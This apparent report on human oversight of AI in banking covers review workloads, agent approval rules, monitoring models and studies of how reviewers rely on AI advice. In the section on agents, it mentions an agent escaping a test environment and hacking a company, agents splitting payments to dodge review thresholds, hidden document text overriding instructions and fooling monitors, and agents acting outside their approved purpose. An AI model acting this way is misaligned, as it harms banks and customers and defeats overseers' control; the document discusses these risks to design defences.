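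The complaint is justified for a bank that treats every tool alike. Suppose the bank has 300 AI uses, and a full validation takes 12 weeks of one person's time. Ten validators, each working 45 weeks a year, would need eight years to validate them all. With risk tiers, the bank could give full validation to the 20 riskiest uses, a one-week review to the next 80 and a half-day check to the other 200. The same ten people could finish in about nine months.

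For the memo tool, the bank can estimate what delay costs. Suppose the redesign frees 50 analysts who each cost $8,000 a month, and the bank has useful work for them elsewhere. Each month of delay then costs $400,000. The bank can weigh this against the cost of an undetected fault. Suppose a fault doubles the memos with a serious error from 40 a month to 80, and one in ten of the extra errors costs the bank $50,000. The fault would cost $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million if nobody found it for a year.

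Testing the tool on 300 old files might take three weeks and cost about $300,000 in delay. If the test reliably finds such a fault, it is worth the cost when the chance of one is above one in eight, and the chance seems higher than that for a tool that misreads a fifth of the figures. A three-month test before launch would cost $1.2 million and be worth it only if the chance were above one in two. On these numbers, the bank should test briefly before launch and do the longer measurement in a pilot, where the analysts using the new process are already saving time.

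## Designing human oversight

Brief testing before launch gets a tool into use sooner, but leaves undetected faults that people have to catch after launch. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A bank could nearly meet that definition by assigning one employee to watch a dashboard, without preventing any errors.

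The Financial Stability Board set a more demanding test in its June draft, which said that overseers need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene" and contrasted this with box-ticking oversight. The OCC similarly wants reviewers to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what a system does, according to the National Law Review. A reviewer needs incentive, which the OCC's list omits, as well as information and time, which the Board's test leaves implicit.

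### What a reviewer needs

An investigator might approve AI-drafted notes that close money-laundering alerts. One note might give summer trade as the reason for a run of large cash deposits at a car wash.

Ability here means that the investigator knows roughly how much money a car wash takes in each week. The investigator also has to know how the tool fails. For instance, it tends to make up an innocent explanation when the file contains none.

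The investigator needs information that the tool did not choose. If the screen shows only the note and three payments that support it, even an expert will probably approve the note. The full account history has to be one click away. The Board advises firms to ask how far the supplier designed a system for this kind of checking before they buy it.

Before launching a system, a bank can calculate how much time staff will need to review its alerts. If checking the customer's history, stated business and press coverage takes 12 minutes per alert, one person can review 35 alerts in a seven-hour day. A bank with 140 alerts a day therefore needs four investigators. If it employs only one, each alert gets three minutes. Greenberg Traurig notes that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight, and so may monitoring that leaves too little time to intervene. Someone monitoring a system has only the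 time between the warning and the harm to act.

Investigators should have authority over the AI tool as well as the individual notes it writes. An investigator who finds the same invented explanation in five notes can reject all five, but the tool can still repeat it in later notes. The bank therefore has to let investigators pause the tool without first asking the manager whose monthly target depends on it.

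Incentives often favour approval unintentionally. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a 15-minute written explanation, every rejection puts the investigator behind schedule. The Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Firms could measure this by having a colleague recheck a sample of both approvals and rejections. This is better than paying people per rejection, which would lead them to reject sound notes.

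*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws on moral philosophy for a related list of conditions: an effective overseer needs power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control is a useful addition, since a tired investigator can meet every other condition and still click through without checking. The paper also argues that these conditions amount to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. Managers can use this as a quick test: if it would be unfair to blame the investigator for missing the car wash, the oversight was not effective.

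Some regulators distrust individual approvals as a safeguard. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important. Their concern is reasonable, because a bank can name a junior reviewer for every decision without making anyone responsible for the reviewers' impossible workload. But accountability at the top works slowly. It gives executives a reason to hire more reviewers, who still have to catch the errors.

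### Forms of oversight

The Board's draft lists six common forms, which firms can combine.

| Form | What people do | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve each output or action before it takes effect | Serious or irreversible decisions that can wait, such as a health insurance claim | Approval becomes a formality as volume grows |
| Human on the loop | Monitor a system that acts by itself, and step in when needed | Frequent actions that are easy to reverse, such as routine customer answers | People may notice too late |
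| Human in command | Decide what the system may do, set its limits and judge its overall effect | Agents that take many steps | Nobody looks at the individual case |
| AI-assisted monitoring, or "AI-in-the-loop" | Respond to alerts that software raises | More systems or actions than people can watch | People see only what the software flags |
| Stop mechanism | Halt the system or narrow what it can do | Any system that acts, such as a trading algorithm | The work still has to get done |
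| Customer appeal | Reconsider a decision that a customer disputes | Decisions about individuals, such as loan refusals | Helps only people who know they can complain |

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests deciding how closely people should be involved based on the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, how reversible its actions are and how many actions it takes. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because a person can review the system's actions afterwards if the bank can fully undo any mistakes. Some decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to approve them. A bank has about a second to decide on a card payment in a shop, so the system has to block or allow it alone, and people deal with the consequences.

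According to InfoCom, the Board's final text also ties the intensity of oversight to how well people can explain the system. This is sensible but awkward in practice, because a system that is hard to explain is also hard to review. Extra approvals help only if the reviewer can check the system's outputs against something else, such as the borrower's accounts.

Human approval also affects a system's risk tier. The OCC's examples, listed in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), put summarising documents for credit memos in the moderate tier because a person must approve the output. AI-assisted underwriting is one tier higher. The law firm advises banks that rely on human review in a risk assessment to ensure that this review does not become what the OCC calls "a nominal click". Records of approvals and interventions can help banks show that it has not.

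Human-on-the-loop oversight depends on choosing the right triggers for alerting an employee. The Board gives the example of a chatbot that answers routine questions and alerts an employee when software detects frustration in the customer's messages. That alert would not go off if the chatbot wrongly told a customer that early repayment is free, because the customer would be pleased. The bank would also need a trigger based on subject, so that an employee sees every answer about fees, or at least a random sample of them.

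A stop mechanism works better with several settings than with a single switch. The Board describes graduated versions in which a system moves in steps from autonomous to human operation. A payment agent might first lose the right to act without approval, then the right to start new tasks, and finally its access to the bank's systems. Someone also has to handle unfinished work. If the bank stops an agent after it has closed a customer's old account but before it has opened the new one, the customer has no account to pay from. According to Quartz (2026), US examiners from the OCC and Federal Reserve discuss AI in every routine examination, and they ask how banks structure human review and whether they can shut systems down in an emergency.

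Appeals reveal only some of the errors. A business that the bank wrongly refused may complain, but one that received a loan it cannot afford will not, at least at first. Whoever hears an appeal should start from the business's accounts, because rereading the same memo would probably lead to the same answer. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should look for other customers with the same problem. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests identifying everyone affected by an AI error, assessing the harm to each, and having someone independent verify that the cleanup is complete.

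### The arithmetic of reviewing everything

Approving every output sounds like the safest choice, and at first it may be. An illustration with the bank's 2,000 monthly credit memos shows how its value can fall as the model improves. Suppose the bank adds a final approval, in which a second person reads each finished memo for ten minutes before the decision. The number of serious errors that pass is

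errors that pass = n × p × (1 − d)

where n is the number of memos, p is the share that contain a serious error, and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. With p at 3% and d at 60%, the calculation is 2,000 × 0.03 × 0.4, so 24 errors pass. The other columns show what happens when a better model cuts p to 1%.

| | Original model | Better model, equally careful reviewers | Better model, laxer reviewers |
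|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Share caught (d) | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Memos with a serious error | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 36 | 12 | 6 |
| Errors that pass | 24 | 8 | 14 |
| Review time per error caught | 9 hours | 28 hours | 56 hours |

Reading all the memos takes about 333 hours a month in every column. Even with laxer reviewers, the number of errors that pass falls from 24 to 14, so a manager who watches only that number will see an improvement. But reviewers now stop six errors instead of 36, and they would have stopped six of the 14 that pass if they had stayed as careful.

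The 30% is an assumption, and real values of d should be sought in experiments on reviewers. d could plausibly fall as errors become rarer. Someone who reads 30 memos a day will meet a serious error about once a day at a 3% error rate, but only about once every three days at 1%. After a week of sound memos, the reviewer has learned that checking rarely finds anything.

Review is worthwhile if the errors it prevents would cost more than the reviewers' time. The testing example assumes that an analyst's time costs about $50 an hour and a serious error costs $5,000 on average. At those rates, the review costs about $16,700 a month. The original reviewers prevented losses of about $180,000 a month, while the laxer ones prevent $30,000. Full review still saves money, but if the error rate fell to 0.5% and reviewers still caught 30% of errors, they would stop only three a month, worth $15,000,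 which is less than the review costs.

### Sampling and risk-based review

A bank in that position could cut the review or aim it better. Checking a particular memo is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where L is the average loss from a serious error in that kind of memo and c is the cost of the check. A careful 40-minute check costs about $33. If it catches 70% of errors and the average loss is $5,000, the check pays when the chance of an error is above about 1%. For a large loan on which an error costs $50,000, it pays at about 0.1%. Large loans therefore deserve a careful check even when the model rarely gets them wrong.

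Now suppose the bank sorts its memos and finds that 400 of the 2,000 contain 12 of the 20 errors. These might be memos that involve one-off income or types of business that were rare in the bank's tests. Reviewers spend 40 minutes on each of these and on 80 others picked at random, which takes 320 hours, slightly less than before. If they catch 70% of the errors in the memos they read, they stop nearly nine errors a month, and about 11 get through instead of 14.

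The gain is modest and depends on how well the bank identifies the riskier memos. If the 400 memos were no riskier than the rest, reviewers would catch only three or four errors and miss about 17, which is worse than reading every memo hurriedly. The Board mentions systems that attach a confidence score to each output, and a bank could use these scores to sort the memos. It should first check on its closed files that outputs with low scores are wrong more often, because a model can give a wrong output a high score.

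The random 80 are there to check whether the sorting still works. Reviewers will find about three errors a year among them if it does and about seven if it is useless. It would take a year or more to be reasonably sure which is the case, so the bank should also test the sorting on old files with known errors.

A random check after the decision is meant to measure quality, but it does nothing for a borrower whose loan the bank has already refused. Where a single mistake could do severe harm, the bank has to check before the decision, however rare mistakes are.

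### Approval rules for agents

An AI agent's actions take effect as it works, so a bank has to decide beforehand which ones need human approval. According to CNA, the Board's final text tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses.

Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks suspicious payments, and an agent investigates them and releases those that look genuine. The OCC lists releasing fraud holds as an example of its most critical tier. The bank might set rules like these (the amounts are illustrative).

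| Proposed action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Release up to $1,000 to someone the customer has paid before | Agent acts alone, at most 200 times a day |
| Release $1,000 to $25,000, or any amount to a new payee | One employee approves |
| Release more than $25,000 | Two employees approve |
| Change a payee's account details or a customer's phone number | Agent has no access |

The daily cap limits how much the bank can lose before people notice a problem. Even if every release were fraudulent, the bank could lose at most $200,000 a day through payments in the top row. Without a cap, an agent releasing 1,000 payments an hour could lose the bank up to $1 million during a lunch break.

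A fraudster can avoid a review threshold by splitting one payment of $9,000 into ten of $900, and so can an AI agent that has learned that large payments are held up. The bank should therefore apply the threshold to the total for each customer and payee over a day or a week, as well as to each payment.

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve a payment. If each independently catches 60% of bad payments, together they catch 84%. But if the second person assumes the first has checked, and catches only 20% of what the first missed, the total is 68%. The bank can keep the checks more independent by giving the two people different tasks, with one phoning the customer and the other examining the payee's account.

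Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority follows similar reasoning in calling for checks throughout a credit assessment. Someone who compares the extracted figures with the accounts looks at different evidence from someone who judges the finished argument, so they are less likely to miss the same error than two people who read the same memo. But each check takes time, and staff can start approving the work without reviewing it, so a bank would do better with two checks that staff have enough time to do than with five rushed ones.

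An approver should see the exact instruction that the agent will send, including the amount and the account number. The agent might describe the payment as "refund of duplicate fee", but that would be true of most refunds and would not help the approver spot one that goes to a stranger's account.

Firms also have to enforce the limits in the payment system, outside the agent. The agent may misread an instruction such as "never release more than $1,000", or hidden text in a document may override it. A payment system that refuses larger payments works even if the agent misunderstands its instructions. CNA cites an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A bank's agent will rarely attempt anything like this, but the case shows why firms shouldn't rely on an agent to stay within its assigned environment.

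The Board's draft recommends restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person executes the payment an agent has prepared. It also suggests limiting an agent's contact with other systems and agents until the firm is confident that this is safe. Before and after launch, staff should try to talk the agent into breaking its rules.

Audit trails let people reconstruct what happened. The Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including what the agent counted as success. An agent that reports "customer satisfied" after releasing a fraudulent payment may have pursued the wrong goal. The payment system's records are stronger evidence than the agent's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones. Each agent also needs its own identifier so that the logs show which one acted.

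A bank can compare the agent's audit trail with what it permitted the agent to do. According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC's examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, if a payment agent starts reading mortgage files, the bank should investigate even if the agent releases payments correctly.

The Board also wants firms to analyse approvals and investigate people who always approve, since they may be rubber-stamping, or approving without real review. A short run of approvals is weak evidence of this. If 1% of an agent's proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of those, the reviewer will approve 50 in a row about three times in four. The same reviewer would approve 1,000 in a row only about once in 400 times, so a record like that is worth discussing with the reviewer.

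### Why the Board dropped "synthetic employees"

The June draft suggested adapting human resources controls to agents in a way that "treats them as synthetic employees". The idea had some practical appeal because banks already know how to give new recruits logins, limits and supervisors. According to CNA, the Board replaced this suggestion with the warning about how agents reason when it strengthened its advice in October, citing feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

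Controls on staff depend on common sense and fear of punishment, which AI agents lack. A bank gives a loan officer a $10,000 limit partly because the officer would notice an absurd request and would fear dismissal or prosecution for abusing the limit. A misguided employee processes perhaps 40 cases before someone notices, while an agent may repeat the same error in thousands.

A bank should set an agent's limit according to its measured error rate and the possible loss, and reconsider the limit after each change to the model, prompt or tools. Good behaviour over time earns an employee more freedom, but it is weaker evidence for an agent, which may have been changed or replaced since. Banks can still give agents unique identifiers and minimum access, as they do employees, because these are ordinary security measures.

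### Credit scoring and insurance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems. In finance, high-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and those that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 covers the deployer, such as a bank that uses a bought scoring system. The bank must assign competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the system and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the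 system works and generally keep its logs for at least six months. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

Both articles are necessary because a well-trained overseer can do little with a system that shows only a score, and an override button is useless if the bank's staff are not allowed to use it. Neither article covers incentives. A bank could comply with their wording while paying its overseers by the number of cases they close, although a supervisory authority might argue that this deprives the overseers of the support they need.

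These duties would mostly not apply to the memo tool, since it assesses companies. But sole traders are individuals, as are directors whose personal finances the bank assesses for a guarantee. A bank that lends to both companies and sole traders may find it simpler to apply one standard.

The delay of these duties to 2 December 2027 also exempts some older systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the EU market before that date will face the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring system outside the rules for years. The exemption is more useful for stable statistical models than for tools built on language models that suppliers keep replacing, since a replacement might count as a substantial modification.

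The European Banking Authority compared the EU AI Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. European banks can therefore build the oversight the Act requires into their existing credit controls instead of setting up a separate system.

### Using AI to monitor AI

People cannot realistically approve every action when agents take thousands a day. The Asian Banker reports that the Board's draft therefore points to human-in-command oversight for agents, and that the Board expects AI-assisted monitoring to become warranted as the number of agents grows. The Board accepts that one agent may sometimes have to help monitor another's intermediate steps.

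Suppose the payment agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten of them are wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing every action would take people 833 hours a day, or the work of about 119 people. If a monitoring model instead checked every action, caught eight of the ten errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct actions, people would have 208 alerts to review. That would take about 17 hours a day, or the work of two and a half people.

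The saving is large, but 200 of the 208 alerts are false. People who see 25 false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss alerts, and if they recognise only 60% of the real ones, the bank stops about five of the ten bad actions. Reducing false alarms may help more than catching a ninth bad action. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, the same staff would get 28 alerts and could spend half an hour on each.

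A monitor, like a grading model, can miss the same things as the system it checks if both run on the same model. Hidden text in a document that causes an agent to release a payment may also cause the monitor to approve it, if the monitor reads the same document. A bank can reduce this risk by using a different model for the monitor and giving it different evidence, such as the payment records, without the agent's stated reasons.

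Ordinary software is better than a monitoring model wherever the bank can write a rule. Enforcing a cap of 200 releases a day takes no judgement, and nobody can persuade the software to make an exception. A monitoring model is more useful for patterns that are hard to specify, such as an agent gradually accepting weaker proof of identity. The Board is clear that the firm and its people remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

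Somebody also has to check the monitor. With two bad actions a day among the 9,792 actions it does not flag, a person who examined 50 of them at random each day would find a bad one about every three months, even if they recognized every bad action they saw. A faster check is to give the monitor 100 known bad actions, in a test environment where no money can move, and count how many it flags. The bank can repeat that test whenever either model changes. It should write new examples each time, based on the frauds and mistakes its staff have seen most recently.

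## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A final approval is worth paying for only if reviewers catch a decent share of the errors. The calculation for the memo bank assumed they catch 60%, or 30% if they are laxer, and neither figure was measured. Researchers have run more than a hundred relevant experiments, but most tested people working with models that score or classify, and few took place in a financial firm.

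### Overseers in lending and hiring

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, tested whether giving a person the final say stops an AI system from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

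The researchers first needed applicants whose behaviour they already knew. In February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public, who did sums for five minutes as a stand-in for job performance and played a trust game as a stand-in for a loan. In the game, each participant received 100 tokens worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how many to return to the lender. On average, participants returned 108.

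The team then trained models to use age, education, income and an interview score to predict who would do well. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left both out. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic lending model was 92% accurate and the fair one 85%.

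That summer, each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well the applicants they chose had actually done. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and the generic model equally often. Even when a model clearly graded one applicant above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than the people who had no AI, though most would have earned more by always following either model.

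Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, their preference for women disappeared, but their bias over nationality remained. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. Their stated preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own, and not automation bias. This describes how often participants overrode the models, but the generic model's prejudice still affected decisions because the overrides did not target it. A bank that looks only at how often its reviewers disagree with a tool could easily mistake this pattern for healthy scepticism.

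The researchers deliberately gave the professionals the same facts about each applicant as the generic model, so a reviewer could add only a personal preference. This made the experiment artificial in an important way, because a credit analyst can open the accounts or phone the borrower.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest that they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Real banks probably share this weakness. The participants also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their past decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend providing both, letting reviewers record their reasons for overriding, and monitoring the final decisions for bias, since testing the model alone would miss any bias that reviewers add.

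### Loan officers who override a credit model

Lending records show the financial value of human overrides. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small-business owners. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021. The company brought officers back in mid-2023, partly because a cap on interest rates prevented the model from charging more to offset the risk of some loans.

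The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company assigns each application at random to an officer, who talks to the borrower online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. For 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, the researchers compared the profit on the officers' terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

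As a share of the money lent, the average gain was only about 0.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 6 points across loans. Officers added 0.2 to 0.5 points more when their notes recorded things the model could not easily know, such as whether the borrower's family would help or the reason for a lawsuit. They did 0.6 to 1 point worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, lagged behind colleagues in approvals, or relied on customer officers in remote areas who were hard to supervise. Signs of fatigue or distrust of the model were associated with losses of up to 1.5 points. The signs of fatigue were working during the busiest hours of the day or on the working days around national holidays.

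The 9% gain should be interpreted with caution. Most of it came from the officers lending about 27% more per loan than the model recommended, and the researchers had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the model's terms. Larger loans are also unusually safe for this company, which recovers almost all its principal, sometimes by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates. Lending the same larger amounts might be costly for a lender that loses the principal when a loan fails.

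*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together, with either limited or rich information about the borrower, and with or without the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, but disagreement between the two helped only up to a point.

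Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a small set of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Evaluators did this best when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other, as when it counted a long trading history as a strength but also marked the business down for being new. Showing evaluators the reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it helped them override the right decisions. As a result, they rejected fewer sound borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones.

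The professionals in the European experiment constantly overrode the advice and gained nothing, so overriding at about the right rate is not enough. The loan evaluators had something to check the advice against. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, in which evaluators improved significantly when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations.

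### Checking text from a language model

These studies are about predictions rather than documents such as credit memos. There seems to be no published experiment in which credit analysts, investigators or other financial professionals check text written by a language model. The closest evidence from professionals is the Boston Consulting Group experiment, in which consultants with GPT-4 chose the wrong brand more often than those without it.

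Two papers from November 2026 measured how people in general handle AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one. These rates fall between the two catch rates assumed for the memo bank, but they are only a rough guide. Patient analysts should do better on misread figures, which they can check against the accounts, and could do far worse on omissions.

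The other paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), looked at what people consulted before deciding. Those who felt more reliant on the AI followed its advice more often and made more use of its explanations, while those who used the underlying evidence felt less reliant on the AI. These are correlations, and wary people may simply be more likely to look things up. Still, the finding supports an interface that opens the source page over one that offers a paragraph of reasons.

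### When a pair does worse than its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain. They did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

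The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone, which matters more to a bank than the average. When people were better, human-AI pairs beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, pairs fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate, show this difference.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
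| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who know birds can tell when the AI has misidentified one, while people who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell when to overrule it, so their interventions reduce accuracy. This hypothesis fits the loan studies well.

Tasks in which people chose between fixed options showed losses, while tasks in which they created something showed gains. The gains were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job, and their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to support redesigning workflows.

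The baseline is also a little unfair to the human-AI pairs, because experimenters learn only after the test whether the human or the AI does better alone. A bank may not know this when it decides how to staff a process, so it has good reason to test the tool and its analysts separately on the same closed files.

Later evidence changes the picture only slightly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, provides the latest pooled result. In October 2026 it still found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so AI alone will now outperform people alone on more bank tasks, and pairs fell furthest short on tasks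 of that kind.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Better AI can also make reviewers perform worse. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software engineering job, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested its participants, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had AI recommendations that they knew were always right, right about 85% of the time or right about 75% of the time. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20.

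Recruiters did better with any AI than with none, but those with the 75% model judged more accurately than those with the 85% model. They also spent longer on each application and opened more of it. The difference in accuracy was statistically clear on a scale that included the recruiters' confidence. It was in the same direction but less certain on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Most of the effect came from experienced recruiters, who used their own knowledge to improve on the weaker model's advice but did worse than novices with the stronger model.

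Dell'Acqua explains the result with a small model of a reviewer who finds checking tiresome. Suppose being right is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of a check subtracts C. The reviewer checks only when the chance that the AI is wrong, judging by what is on the screen, is greater than C. If C is 0.02, a check always finds any error, and all memos look alike, a reviewer of 2,000 memos behaves as follows.

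| Share of memos with an error | Does the reviewer check? | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Yes, every memo | 0 of 60 |
| 1% | No | 20 of 20 |
| 0.1% | No | 2 of 2 |

The worst result comes from a tool of middling accuracy, which is accurate enough that the reviewer stops checking but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. Real reviewers do not stop so abruptly, because they still check memos that look odd, even when errors are rare. The errors they miss are then in memos that look fine, as most memos from a language model do.

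The reviewer's rule for when to check resembles the bank's, but the reviewer has less to lose from an error. A serious error costs the bank $5,000 on average, while the reviewer may face only an awkward conversation a year later, if anyone traces the error. Reviewers will therefore stop checking well before further checks stop being worthwhile for the bank.

The recruiters faced advice that was wrong 15% or 25% of the time, far more often than a reviewer of finished memos encounters a serious error. The claim about errors at 1% rests on the model and has not been tested directly in finance. A tool that misreads fewer figures leaves fewer errors to catch, so the experiment does not justify buying a worse one. Dell'Acqua suggests designing AI to keep people engaged where their attention matters, and thinks stronger incentives might also help.

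### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) measure it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by asking people for a judgement before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that a person corrects after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that a person keeps after wrong advice.

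A bank could measure how often investigators accept an AI tool's wrong recommendations and how often they reject its correct ones. It could use, for example, 100 old money-laundering alerts whose proper outcome it knows. The investigator decides whether to close or escalate each alert, sees the tool's recommendation, and decides again.

| First judgement | Tool's advice | Alerts | Right in the end |
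|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. The investigator alone was right on 75 alerts and the tool alone on 85, so the pair's 81 is better than the person and worse than the tool, the usual result in the meta-analysis. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for the pair to beat the tool:

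relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA

IA is the number of alerts where the person was right first and the advice was wrong, and CA is the number where the person was wrong first and the advice was right. Here the investigator kept the right answer on 0.4 × 10 = 4 alerts where the advice was wrong, and rejected correct advice on 0.4 × 20 = 8. An investigator who kept seven of the ten right answers and accepted 16 of the 20 corrections would reach 88 and beat the tool. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only for results like that, where the person and the tool together outperform either alone.

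Most banks log only how often reviewers agree with the tool, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. In the example, the investigator ends up agreeing with the tool on 88 alerts. An investigator who accepted all of its correct advice and resisted all of its wrong advice would agree on 90 and be right on 95, but the logs for the two would look almost the same.

The test needs many alerts. With ten cases in which the investigator's first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. A bank would have to pool several hundred alerts, or results from several investigators, before drawing conclusions.

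### Explanations and confidence scores

Firms often try to improve reviews by having the AI explain its output, but the evidence that this helps is poor. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well human-AI pairs performed.

Schemmer and colleagues tested explanations of AI advice on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. One group saw the words that had most influenced the model. Relative AI reliance, a measure of how well people take good advice, rose from 29.6% without explanations to 38.9% with them, a change at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance, a measure of how well people resist bad advice, was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, which was no real difference.

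Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's errors. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were better at accepting right advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed influential features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 points depending on the format, but only because people followed the AI more, whether or not it was right. People corrected its errors less often when the advice was split into a separate recommendation for each kind of input.

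The loan experiments, where showing the algorithm's reasons did help, seem to contradict this. The difference is probably that the loan evaluators knew lending and could check the reasons against a file, whereas the people judging hotel reviews were right only about 55% of the time on their own. Researchers computed the influential words in the hotel-review experiment from the model's own behaviour, but the reasons a language model writes may not be the real reasons for its output.

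Confidence scores may still be useful for sorting memos, since that does not depend on reviewers reacting sensibly to a number on the screen.

### Incentives, planted errors and judging first

Pay affects reviews, sometimes in ways the employer did not intend. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a bank that began paying loan officers by the volume they lent. New loans rose by 31% and default rates by 24%, and the officers overlooked unfavourable information that did not appear in the borrower's figures. The study did not involve AI, but a daily memo quota carries the same risk.

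In July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging officers on how well their loans performed as well as on how many they approved. Chen and colleagues found that after the change, information from conversations with borrowers added more value and conflicts of interest did less harm. Fatigue and distrust of the model did more harm, perhaps because officers with more at stake second-guessed the model more. Paying for quality is better than paying for volume, but it does not prevent fatigue, which a bank has to address through workload.

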